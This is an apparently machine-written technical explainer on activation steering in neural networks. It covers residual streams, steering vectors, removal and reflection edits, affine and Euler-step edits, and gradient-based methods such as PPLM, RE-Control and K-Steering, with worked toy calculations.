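# Inference-time editing of hidden activations in neural networks

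## Hidden activations and how they are edited while a model runs

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. The multipliers are its weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. For each new input, the network computes a large set of intermediate numbers, uses them to produce an output and then discards them. Running a trained network is usually called inference, and inference-time editing means changing some of those intermediate numbers during the run without changing the weights. In work on language models, this is mostly called activation steering.

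People edit activations to control behaviour, for instance to make a chatbot's answers shorter or less toxic without retraining it. They also edit activations to test what a representation does. A successful edit is not conclusive evidence, because interventions with the same effect on behaviour do not necessarily identify a single internal representation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) addresses this problem.

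Activation editing is older than today's language models. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) traces it to image generators of the 2010s, in which moving a hidden vector along a line could change the expression on a face, and to a "sentiment neuron" that researchers found in a text model in 2017. Fixing that neuron's value pushed the generated text towards a chosen sentiment. By 2020, the Plug and Play Language Model used a separate classifier to determine how to change a language model's activations.

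### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and then a feed-forward step (the MLP) processes each position separately.

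A hidden activation is the vector a network computes at one layer for one token position. The model's design fixes its length, which is 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, and up to tens of thousands in large ones. People can tell very little from looking at these numbers, so they rarely edit activations by setting individual numbers by hand.

Layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing h for the activation that enters a layer at one position, the layer computes

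h_mid = h + Attention(h and the activations at earlier positions)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

and passes h_next to the layer above. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer adds therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer actively cancels it, so a vector that an experimenter adds halfway up can still affect the output at the top. The network's own parts work in much the same way. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, each neuron in an MLP adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is in that context.

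After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs again to get the next token. A 200-token answer takes about 200 passes through all the layers, and the activations can be edited during each pass.

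### Where the edit enters

To make an edit, one chooses a layer and one or more token positions. The model runs normally up to that layer, where a function takes the activation h and returns an altered activation h'. The remaining layers then run on h' instead of h, with their weights unchanged. Programmers usually implement this with a hook, a small function that the programming library runs whenever the model reaches a given layer.

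The change then passes through the remaining layers at the same position and alters the probabilities for the next token. It also reaches later positions, because their attention steps draw on the edited activation. If the edit leads the model to pick a different token, every later prediction is based on text that includes that token. An edit at a single position can therefore influence a whole answer. When an edited model writes something unusual at token 150, it can be hard to tell how much comes from the edit at that token and how much from what the model has already written.

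### The steering vector

The simplest edit adds the same vector every time:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α, its strength, is an ordinary number. A negative α pushes the activation the opposite way. The standard recipe for v is a difference of means. One collects activations from examples that show a behaviour and from examples that do not, averages each group, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

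Suppose a toy network's activations have only three numbers, and we want to steer it towards brief answers. Two examples with brief answers produce the activations (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), whose mean is (3, 1, 1). Two examples with long answers produce (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2), whose mean is (1, 2, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the means, v = (2, −1, 0). A new prompt produces h = (1, 2, 3) at the chosen layer, and the edit adds αv to it. With α = 0.5, the later layers receive h' = (2, 1.5, 3). With α = 2, they receive (5, 0, 3).

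The edit leaves the third number unchanged. That number varies among the examples, but its average is the same in both groups, so it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. With a single pair of examples, it might not cancel. Subtracting (1, 1, 0) from (4, 1, 2), for instance, would give v = (3, 0, 2), with a large third component that has nothing to do with brevity.

Two methods from 2023 differ in how many pairs of prompts they use to compute v. Activation Addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, uses one pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The experimenter runs the model on each, subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and adds the scaled difference to the residual stream at the same layer while the model processes a user's prompt. With a vector for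 weddings, at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over a whole dataset of pairs to reduce noise. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter for the behaviour and the other with the letter for its opposite. They read the activations at that letter, the only token that differs between the two prompts.

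How well steering works can depend on which text and token positions the activations come from. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied only these and kept the edit the same. When they used the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, just before the model starts to answer, steering succeeded 48% of the time on average over three models. When they averaged over the tokens of answers that already displayed the behaviour, it succeeded 20% of the time. Their explanation is that the useful activations are those in which the model is about to produce the behaviour, rather than those in which it has just produced it.

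The strength α matters as much as the direction v. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effects of α in a simplified model and checks them on eleven language models. As α grows, the probability that the wanted concept appears in the output mostly follows an S-shaped curve. The probability of most individual words rises to a peak, then falls as a few words take over. The model's general prediction error rises with the square of α near zero, so a small edit adds little error and a larger one adds disproportionately more. At extreme strengths the output no longer depends on the prompt, because transformers rescale the residual stream before computing the final scores. When αv is far larger than everything else in the sum, only v remains after rescaling.

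Increasing α does not necessarily produce more of the same behaviour. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He trained the vector specifically to do this, and a difference of means may never behave this way.

### How editing differs from prompting and fine-tuning

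Editing hidden activations changes neither the input text, as prompting does, nor the weights, as fine-tuning does. The edit stops when the hook is removed, so it is easy to reverse, which Ostermann and colleagues count among its main advantages over fine-tuning. It is also invisible from the outside. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic at first listed steering vectors among the hidden safeguards that would limit its model Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI, but dropped the plan within 48 hours after a hostile reaction.

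Editing activations is not sharply separate from prompting, since a prompt also works through activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of edit whose strength varies from token to token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, changing the activation of one existing token gives an attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention step) exactly the output it would have had if a token had been added to the prompt. The proof covers one layer and holds the other activations fixed, so it does not show that the two methods are interchangeable across a whole model. Combining them can also have a larger effect than using either alone. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to answers showing corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction. It was 0.57 with no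 intervention, 0.79 with a written instruction alone, 0.83 with the steering vector alone and 0.93 with both.

Some edits can also be built into the weights. One common edit removes the component of h along a chosen direction. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, show how to get the same effect by permanently changing the weight matrices that feed the residual stream. There is then no hook to remove, and the model has been changed in the same sense as a fine-tuned one.

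### Three things that "repetition" can mean

Papers on activation editing describe three different procedures that all involve using an edit more than once.

An edit can be applied several times at one layer and one token. The first application changes h to h', the second changes h' to h'', and so on, and only the last result goes on to the next layer. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained network to compute a new direction from the current activation at each application, with three applications at layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models. The step size is how far one application moves the activation, and the number of applications times the step size is the horizon, T, the total amount of editing. A fixed steering vector is the special case in which the direction never changes, so repeated applications do nothing that a single larger one can't. In the toy example,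 adding 0.5v four times gives (5, 0, 3), just as adding 2v once does.

The hook stays in place while the model generates text, so it edits each new token's activation once. Panickssery and colleagues edit every position after the user's prompt. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes weakening the edit as the answer goes on, because constant editing caused problems in multi-step reasoning tasks. Zhu and Zhu edit only a short span that begins at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, editing a short span, sometimes a single token, often kept much of the effect of editing the whole answer and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

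An edit can be applied once at each of several layers. The removal edit that Glass and colleagues describe acts at every layer during a single pass. Between one application and the next, a layer of the network processes the activation.

The procedures can be combined freely, which is one reason descriptions of them are easy to misread. Applying an edit three times at one layer for each of 100 new tokens uses it 300 times. Applying it once at each of three layers for the same tokens also uses it 300 times, but no activation goes directly from one application into another. From here on, "repeated editing" means applying an edit several times at one layer and one token. This is the main subject, though it is still the less common design. Of the eleven earlier methods that Jin and colleagues list in their survey, four use several steps.

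### The unedited baseline

An edit's effect is measured against the unedited baseline, which is the same model run on the same prompts with the same sampling settings, but without the edit. For a steering vector, this is equivalent to setting α to 0. The sampling settings must match because a model that samples tokens at random gives different answers to the same prompt from run to run, and a change in how it samples can look like an effect of the edit.

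Panickssery and colleagues report this baseline next to their edited results. For hallucination, the average probability of the matching answer in Llama 2 13B Chat was 0.54 at α = 0 and 0.78 at α = 1. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, it was 0.63 without the vector and 0.60 with it. Without the baseline, a reader could mistake the 0.60 for a sign that the vector had made the model sycophantic.

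## What repeating an edit does mathematically

Write f for an edit, so that f(h) is the activation after one application. After n applications the result is

fⁿ(h) = f(f(… f(h) …)), with n copies of f.

The superscript n in fⁿ(h) is the number of times the edit is applied, not a power, so f⁰(h) = h is the unedited baseline. The displacement of an edit is the change it makes, f(h) − h. Adding a fixed steering vector n times produces n times the first displacement, but this is not true of most other edits.

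### Adding, removing and reflecting

With a fixed vector, as the toy example showed, adding αv n times is the same as adding nαv once.

Many implementations break this rule by rescaling the result to h's original length after adding the vector. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* describes this rescaling as a way to avoid distortions in later layers. Suppose h and v both have length 1 and are at right angles, and α = 1. Each application then halves the remaining angle between h and v, so h has turned 45 degrees towards v after the first application, 67.5 after the second and 78.75 after the third. Adding 3v at once and then rescaling turns h by 71.6 degrees. The result therefore depends on whether the code rescales after every application or only once at the end.

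Removing a direction behaves differently again. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, a theory of steering for language and image models, write the standard removal edit as

f(h) = h − (d·h)d,

where d is a vector of length 1 and the dot product d·h measures how much of h lies along d. In the toy network with v = (2, −1, 0), adding 2v turned (1, 2, 3) into (5, 0, 3). Removing the direction of v from (5, 0, 3) gives back (1, 2, 3), because that activation happened to have no component along v. A second removal changes nothing, since d·h is now zero. Mathematicians call such an edit idempotent.

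This depends on d having length 1. If the formula uses v instead, whose squared length is 5, each application multiplies the dot product with v by 1 − 5 = −4. The dot product goes from 10 to −40 to 160, so the edit strengthens the feature it was meant to erase.

Repeating a full removal at the same layer has no further effect, but repeating it at successive layers can, since each layer may add a new component along d. Glass and colleagues also use a partial removal, h − a(d·h)d with a between 0 and 1, and an amplification, h + a(d·h)d. At a single layer, n applications multiply the component along d by (1 − a)ⁿ or (1 + a)ⁿ. With a = 0.5, three partial removals leave an eighth of the component, and three amplifications make it 3.375 times as large. Amplification cannot create a feature that is absent. For example, the activation (1, 2, 3) has no component along v, so amplifying along v any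 number of times leaves it unchanged, while adding v once changes it.

Glass and colleagues build their amplification into the weights, which scales each layer's contribution once, before it joins the residual stream. A hook that scaled the whole residual stream at every layer would be a much stronger edit, because it would scale the early layers' contributions again at each later layer. Full removal has the same effect either way, because removing a component twice is the same as removing it once.

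Doubling the amount removed gives a reflection, f(h) = h − 2(d·h)d, which Gaintseva and colleagues use to switch a concept to its opposite. It sends (5, 0, 3) to (−3, 4, 3), its mirror image in the plane at right angles to d, and a second application sends it back. Any even number of reflections is the same as no edit, so a programmer who accidentally attaches the same hook twice will see no effect and may conclude that the method doesn't work. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes an older method, Householder pseudo-rotation, that leaves an activation alone if a trained classifier already places it on the wanted side of the plane, which prevents a second reflection from undoing the first.

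### Affine edits and fixed points

Addition, removal, amplification and unconditional reflection all have the form f(h) = Ah + b, where the matrix A stretches and mixes the entries of h and the vector b shifts the result. Such a map is called affine. To see what repetition does to it, look for a fixed point, an activation h* that the edit leaves unchanged, so that h* = Ah* + b. Subtracting this equation from f(h) = Ah + b gives f(h) − h* = A(h − h*), and after n applications

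fⁿ(h) − h* = Aⁿ(h − h*).

Each application therefore multiplies the gap between the activation and the fixed point by A. Along an eigenvector of A, this just multiplies the gap by a number, the eigenvalue λ, so after n applications that part of the gap is λⁿ times its original value. It shrinks towards zero if |λ| < 1 and grows without limit if |λ| > 1. If λ is negative, the activation switches sides of the fixed point with each application. Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case the activation spirals around the fixed point, inwards if |λ| < 1 and outwards if |λ| > 1.

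| Edit | λ along d | After n applications |
|---|---|---|
| Adding αv (d is the direction of v) | 1 | Shifted by nαv, with no fixed point |
| Removing d | 0 | Same as after one |
| Reflecting | −1 | Back at the start if n is even |
| Partial removal | 1 − a | Component along d shrinks by (1 − a)ⁿ |
| Amplification | 1 + a | Component along d grows by (1 + a)ⁿ |

Repeating an edit can give a different result from multiplying its first displacement by the number of applications. Take the one-dimensional edit f(h) = 0.5h + 1, starting at h = 0. Repeated application gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the fixed point 2. The first displacement is 1, so multiplying would give 1, 2, 3, 4. Starting from h = 4, the same edit lowers the activation to 3, 2.5 and 2.25, so the direction of the edit depends on the starting activation.

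Some learned edits have this form. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) fits a separate straight-line formula to each entry of the activation, to map activations from a source set of examples onto those from a target set. For bell-shaped distributions, the slope is the target's spread divided by the source's. If the source has mean 0 and spread 2, and the target has mean 1 and spread 1, the formula is 0.5h + 1. Applying it once gives the target's mean of 1 and spread of 1. Applying it again gives mean 1.5 and spread 0.5, which overshoots the target. Further applications move every activation towards 2 and erase the differences between them. If the target has the larger spread, the slope exceeds 1 and repetition drives the activations apart. The map is a plain shift only when the spreads are equal, and repeating it then produces a larger shift.

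The same caution applies to maps with a full matrix. *SAKE* (2025), a method for changing facts that a language model has learned, computes A from the covariances of the source and target activations. This matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so repeating the edit stretches or shrinks activations but never flips them or moves them in circles. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026), which steers image generators away from unsafe pictures, includes a baseline map whose matrix is trained without constraints. Such a matrix can also rotate activations, and its eigenvalues need not be below 1 in absolute value.

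Some learned affine edits do not compound when repeated. LEACE, an erasure method that Gaintseva and colleagues build on, uses the affine map that changes activations least while removing every linear trace of a concept. Its matrix equals its own square, so a second application changes nothing. Their LEACE-Switch subtracts twice the part that LEACE removes, so a second application undoes the first, as with a reflection. Both edits are centered on the mean of the data instead of zero. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that they reduce to the simple removal and reflection formulas when the data has zero mean and equal, uncorrelated spread in every direction.

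### Edits whose direction depends on the activation

A velocity field is a function v(h) that gives a direction and a speed at every point of activation space. An edit based on one has the form f(h) = h + s·v(h), where s is the step size, and each application recomputes v(h) at the current activation. The one-dimensional edit above is an example, because 0.5h + 1 can be written as h + 0.5(2 − h), with s = 0.5 and v(h) = 2 − h. This field points towards 2 from both sides and weakens as the activation gets closer to 2.

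Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESTEER*, connect such edits to differential equations. They start from ordinary vector addition, written as h + T·v(h), and imagine that the activation moves continuously through activation space, with v(h) as its velocity:

dh/dt = v(h), starting from the unedited activation at t = 0.

Over a short time s, the activation moves by roughly s·v(h). Replacing the continuous motion with that short straight move is an Euler step, the oldest and simplest way of solving a differential equation numerically. With s = T there is a single step, and it is exactly ordinary vector addition. Dividing the horizon T into N equal steps gives

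h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N)·v(h_k), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

Zhao and colleagues' own method derives the field from a trained scoring function and scales it to length 1 everywhere. Each of the N steps therefore moves the activation by exactly T/N, so the full path has length T. The straight-line distance between start and finish is shorter than T if the path bends.

The "time" t here measures only progress through the edit, not token order or depth in the network. Some other work does treat depth as time, with each layer as an Euler step of size 1. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys such work.

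If v is the same everywhere, a single step is exact, so extra steps don't improve accuracy. Dalili and colleagues point out that the difference-of-means vector is constant in this way. Of the methods they compare, four take one step per activation, and only ODESteer and their own method take several.

The field v(x, y) = (−y, x) shows what happens when the direction changes. It is perpendicular to the line from the origin at every point, so the exact motion is a circle. Starting at (1, 0) with T = π/2, the activation should make a quarter turn and end at (0, 1). A single Euler step computes the direction only at the start, where it points straight up, so the activation ends at (1, 1.571), which is too far from the origin and has not turned far enough. Shorter steps reduce the error because each one recomputes the direction.

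| Steps | Step size | Final length | Angle turned | Distance from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.571 | 1.86 | 57.5° | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.785 | 1.62 | 76.3° | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.157 | 1.13 | 89.3° | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 1.01 | 89.99° | 0.012 |

Taking ten times as many steps cuts the error to about a tenth. An Euler step treats the velocity as constant, which introduces an error of about s²/2 times the rate at which the velocity changes. Over N = T/s steps, these errors add up to roughly T·s/2, or T²/(2N), times that rate. In this example the rate is 1, so the formula gives an error of 0.123 for ten steps, close to the actual 0.13. For a single step the error grows with T², as Zhao and colleagues note, so one large step becomes less reliable as the edit gets stronger. The estimate is rough because later steps can magnify or shrink earlier errors.

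The length comes out too large because each Euler step here is a linear map with eigenvalues 1 ± s·i, whose absolute value, √(1 + s²), is slightly above 1, so the activation spirals outwards. Rescaling to the original length after each step would correct the length but not the angle. Dalili and colleagues avoid the problem by moving activations along arcs of a sphere instead of straight lines. In this example, a single step along an arc of length π/2 from (1, 0) in the initial direction ends exactly at (0, 1), because the true path is itself such an arc. A path that bends within the sphere would still need several steps.

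*When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which studies the same kind of stepping in models that choose actions, says that a single Euler step is exact only if the flow is straight. "Straight" has to include constant speed. For example, the field v(h) = 2 − h moves an activation along a line, but the activation slows as h increases from 0 towards 2. From h = 0 with T = 1, a single Euler step uses the initial speed of 2 throughout and reaches 2, while the exact motion reaches only 1.264.

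A curved path does not always require small steps, though. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) learns a curve through the activation space of an image generator, together with an encoder that estimates how far along the curve an activation lies. The edit advances that position by α, then adds the new point on the curve minus the old one to the activation. If the encoder estimates the position correctly after the first move, two moves of α equal one move of 2α, because the edit computes each endpoint from the curve instead of extrapolating from the direction at the start. Any error in that estimate makes the two results differ. When the curve is a straight line, the edit becomes a fixed steering vector.

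### More steps or a longer horizon

Using "more steps" can mean two different things. Adding steps of the same size lengthens the horizon and increases the amount of editing. Dividing the same horizon into more, shorter steps makes the result follow the velocity field more accurately. The field v(h) = 2 − h, starting from h = 0, shows the difference.

| Steps | Horizon at step size 0.5 | Result | Step size at horizon 1 | Result |
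|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.875 | 0.25 | 1.367 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.998 | 0.1 | 1.303 |
| Limit | no limit | 2 | 0 | 1.264 |

Taking more steps moves the activation further if the step size is fixed. If the horizon (the step size times the number of steps) is fixed instead, the activation moves less far as steps are added, because a single large step overshoots and shorter ones correct this. An experimenter who reports only the number of steps leaves out whether the step size or the horizon was fixed.

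Taking more steps strengthens the steering only if the step size stays the same. Zhao and colleagues omit this condition when they write in their introduction that "taking more steps corresponds to applying stronger steering". In their experiments, they divide a chosen horizon T into ten steps, and they hold T constant when they test the effect of step count. Jin and colleagues state that they keep the number of steps fixed and set the strength by changing T, so a larger T makes each step larger. Comparing the repeated edit with a one-step control, which applies the same edit once at the full horizon, shows what repetition adds at a given strength.

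Large steps can make repeated edits unstable as well as inaccurate. With v(h) = 2 − h, a step size of 2 turns the edit into f(h) = 4 − h, which is a reflection around 2, so an activation that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 4 forever. With a step size of 3, it goes from 0 to 6, then to −6, then to 18. The exact motion settles at 2 from any starting point, so the instability comes entirely from the step size. Strengthening an edit by raising T with N fixed increases the step size, so it can cause this instability even though the learned field is unchanged.

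Accuracy here also means only how closely the steps follow the field. If the field points the wrong way, a hundred short steps will lead to the wrong activation, and a less accurate single step might do less harm. Whether shorter steps improve a model's output therefore has to be tested experimentally.

In some methods, each step can correct errors from earlier steps. *Activation Flow* (2026) plans a path for the model's output scores, divides it into N parts, and at each step computes a change to the activation that should move the scores along by one part. In the plain Euler version, any shortfall accumulates. A corrected version measures the current scores and computes the change needed to reach the next planned point, so each step includes any distance missed earlier. The paper compares this with gradient descent, where every step targets the final scores and there is no path to divide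 in advance. If the step size is small enough for gradient descent to converge, extra steps bring the activation closer to a fixed point, and it stops changing once the scores match the target.

### Running an edit twice

For the velocity fields discussed so far, running an edit twice with horizon T is the same as running it once with horizon 2T, provided the step size is the same. If each run with horizon T takes N steps, the run with horizon 2T must take 2N. Doubling T while keeping N fixed doubles the step size, which gives a different result. In the table above, two steps of size 0.5 end at 1.5, and one step of size 1 ends at 2.

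Even this limited rule fails when the field also depends on time. Jin and colleagues' network receives the current activation, a description of the wanted concept, and a clock reading t. Leaving out the concept, their update is

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N)·v(h_k, kT/N).

In an edit with N steps, the clock starts at 0 and rises by T/N at each step. Running the whole edit again resets the clock to 0. Two runs with T = 1 and three steps each therefore use the times 0, 1/3, 2/3, 0, 1/3, 2/3. A single run with T = 2 and six steps uses 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 4/3, 5/3, so its second half depends on velocities that the two short runs never compute.

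Suppose a field points east at speed 1 until t = 1 and north at speed 1 after that. Starting at (0, 0), a run with T = 1 ends at (1, 0). A second such run restarts at t = 0, so it also moves east and ends at (2, 0). A single run with T = 2 from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). The total amount of editing is the same in both cases, but the results lie in different directions from the starting point.

The learned edits have a similar shape. Jin and colleagues trained a ten-step version of their network and compared the directions of its steps by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At horizons of 2 and 3, the late steps had similarities above 0.7 with one another but below 0.25 with the early steps. The paths start in a direction shared by all the concepts, then bend towards a region specific to each concept. Restarting the clock would give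 the network the early time values again when the activation is already past the bend. The velocity also depends on the activation, so the network would not simply repeat its early steps, but there is no reason to expect the same result as from a longer run.

Some clocks also have a fixed end time. *UniSteer* (2026) trains its velocity field only for t between 0 and 1, where 0 is a starting state drawn from a simple distribution and 1 is an activation that fits a text description. Setting the horizon to 2 would require velocities at times the network was not trained on. When the field covers later times, splitting a long run into two gives the same result if the second run starts its clock at T, where the first one stopped, and keeps the same step size.

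## Deriving each edit step from a trained scoring function

One way to obtain a velocity field is to train a function that scores activations and then follow its gradient. The scoring function q maps an activation h to a number that should be high when h goes with the wanted behaviour and low when it does not. The gradient ∇q(h) lists how fast the score changes with each entry of h, and it points in the direction that raises the score fastest. Training a network also uses gradients, but to change weights instead of activations.

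To build such an edit, researchers run the model on examples, record its activations at a chosen layer, label or rate them, and train q on the result. When the model later generates text, the edit moves an activation up the gradient N times:

h_{k+1} = h_k + s·∇q(h_k), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

These are the Euler steps of the previous section with ∇q as the velocity field, so each application computes the gradient afresh.

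If the score is linear, q(h) = w·h + b, recomputing the gradient at each step makes no difference because the gradient is w everywhere. N steps with step size s add N·s·w, just as a fixed steering vector would. Converting the linear score into a probability makes the gradient's length vary with h but not its direction. The direction can change between steps only if the score is nonlinear even before this conversion.

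Suppose a toy network's activations have two numbers, x and y, and the wanted behaviour appears when both have the same sign. The training set contains (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with the behaviour, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) without it. Both groups average to (0, 0), so a difference of means gives no direction, and no straight line separates the groups. The score q = xy does separate them, because it is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second. Its gradient is (y, x). The edit below starts from a new activation, (2, −1), and uses a step size of 0.5.

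| Steps taken | Activation | Gradient there | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | −2 |
| 1 | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1.5) | 0 |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.75) | (0.75, 1.5) | 1.13 |
| 3 | (1.875, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.875) | 2.81 |

The first step lowers x and the third raises it. The one-step control takes a single step of size 1.5 using only the first gradient, and ends at (0.5, 2) with a score of 1.

### Climbing a score before each new token

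Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used gradient steps of this kind to control the topic and sentiment of text from GPT-2. Their score is log p(a|x), the log-probability that a text x has an attribute a. They computed it from either a list of topic words, which needs no training, or a one-layer classifier with about a thousand weights per attribute.

They edit stored keys and values instead of the residual stream. For every token already processed, each attention layer keeps two vectors, a key and a value, which the attention steps at later positions use to find and collect information. Write H for all of these vectors together and ΔH for the total change to them, which starts at zero. Each step is

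ΔH ← ΔH + α·∇log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^c,

where α is the step size and the double bars denote length. The exponent c sets how much the steepness of the score matters. With c = 0 a steeper score gives a longer step, and with c = 1 every step has length α. Dathathri and colleagues repeat the step 3 to 10 times before each new token, computing the length separately for each layer. They then run the model on the altered keys and values to get new probabilities for the next token. They describe the changes as "gradual reinterpretations of the past", since the text so far stays the same while its stored representation moves.

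Each of these steps takes a lot of computation because the score depends on H through the language model, and computing the gradient requires backpropagating through that model. Most later methods train the scorer directly on the activations they edit, so each step needs only the gradient of a small function.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RE-Control, which derives each edit step from a value function V. V is a network with two or three layers that takes the activation at an unfinished point in an answer and predicts the reward the finished answer will get. The rewards come from a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences between answers. If half the likely continuations of an unfinished answer would earn a reward of 1 and half would earn 0, its value should be 0.5.

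To train V, Kong and colleagues sample several answers to each prompt from the unedited model, compute the reward for each finished answer, and record the activation at every token. V should equal the reward at the last token and, at every earlier token, the average value of V at the next token over the ways the answer could continue. Training minimises the squared difference between V and these targets, which passes information about the final reward back to earlier tokens.

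At run time the change u starts at zero, and the edit repeats

u ← u + α∇V(h + u)

n times before the model picks a token. In Kong and colleagues' experiments h is the activation after the last layer. No later attention step uses that activation, so the edit influences the rest of the answer only through the choice of token. Dathathri and colleagues' changes to keys and values also reach the computation at later positions directly.

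V estimates the reward that the model would earn if it continued without editing, but the edit stays on for the rest of the answer. One could address this mismatch by collecting new answers from the edited model, retraining V on them and repeating. Kong and colleagues stop after one round to keep the edited model close to the original. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps the same value function and gradient-based editing, but adds a margin loss and a regulariser to the original training loss on rewards. Both additions use the activations of preferred and rejected answers.

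### Scoring several behaviours at once

A value function combines everything the reward model measures into one number. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) presents K-Steering, which instead uses a classifier with one output per behaviour, so a user can choose which behaviours to encourage or suppress without retraining anything. One of the paper's classifiers covers six conversational tones, such as expert and empathetic, and another covers ten debating styles.

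The classifier is a small network. It takes one activation, passes it through two hidden layers of 256 units each, and returns a score for each class, called a logit. Oozeer and colleagues train it for 30 passes through the data with the usual loss for classification. For the edit they use the raw logits instead of the probabilities. If W is the set of wanted classes and U the set of unwanted ones, the loss is

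L(h) = −(mean logit over W) + (mean logit over U),

without the second term if there is nothing to avoid. Reducing L means climbing −L, which is the scoring function in this method. To make an argument rely more on data and less on straw men, for instance, one puts "empirical grounding" in W and "straw man reframing" in U. The loop is

h_{k+1} = h_k − αγ^k·∇L(h_k), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

When the decay rate γ is below 1, the step size shrinks at each step. If α = 1 and γ = 0.5, the step sizes are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Over N steps, they sum to α(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), which never exceeds α/(1 − γ), or 2 in this example. The gradient is not normalised, so the distance the activation moves also depends on the gradient's magnitude.

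The scoring function's hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. The logits are therefore exactly linear within each of many small regions of activation space, and their gradient changes only when the activation crosses a boundary where a unit switches on or off. If all the steps stay within one region, a single longer step could achieve the same result.

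The edit applies to every token position at once, and the loss averages the logits over all positions. The classifier processes each position separately, so the gradient at each position is computed from the activation there alone and then divided by the number of positions. As the algorithm is written, the averaging only makes the steps shorter on longer texts, although Oozeer and colleagues argue that editing all positions together with an averaged loss lets the edit take account of the whole sequence.

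K-Steering also has a single-step variant for removing behaviours. It computes the gradient g of the mean unwanted logit and reflects the activation:

h' = h − 2·(h·g)/(g·g)·g.

Oozeer and colleagues call this projection removal, though the factor of 2 makes it a reflection. The edit needs one gradient and no step size. With a linear scorer, it would be the fixed reflection from the previous section, but here the hyperplane of reflection depends on the activation. Like any unconditional reflection, it can move an activation to the unwanted side when no correction was needed.

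### Scoring by how common an activation is in each group

ODESteer, the method of Zhao and colleagues, starts from a definition of what the score should be. Let p₊(h) be how densely activations from good examples are packed around h, and p₋(h) the same for bad examples. The score is the log-density ratio

q(h) = log(p₊(h)/p₋(h)).

It is positive where good activations are more common, negative where bad ones are, and zero where the two are equally common.

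Two standard steering vectors follow from the same score under simpler assumptions, each giving the same direction for every activation. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with unit spread in every direction, the gradient of q is the difference between their means. If q comes from applying logistic regression, a classifier that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, to the raw activations, then q is linear and its gradient is the vector of weights.

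Logistic regression can estimate the ratio because of a short piece of algebra. Suppose the training set has N₊ good and N₋ bad activations, and let P(h) be the probability that an activation found at h is a good one. Then P/(1 − P) = N₊p₊/(N₋p₋), and so

q(h) = log(P/(1 − P)) + log(N₋/N₊).

The last term is a constant that corrects for unequal group sizes. It does not affect the gradient.

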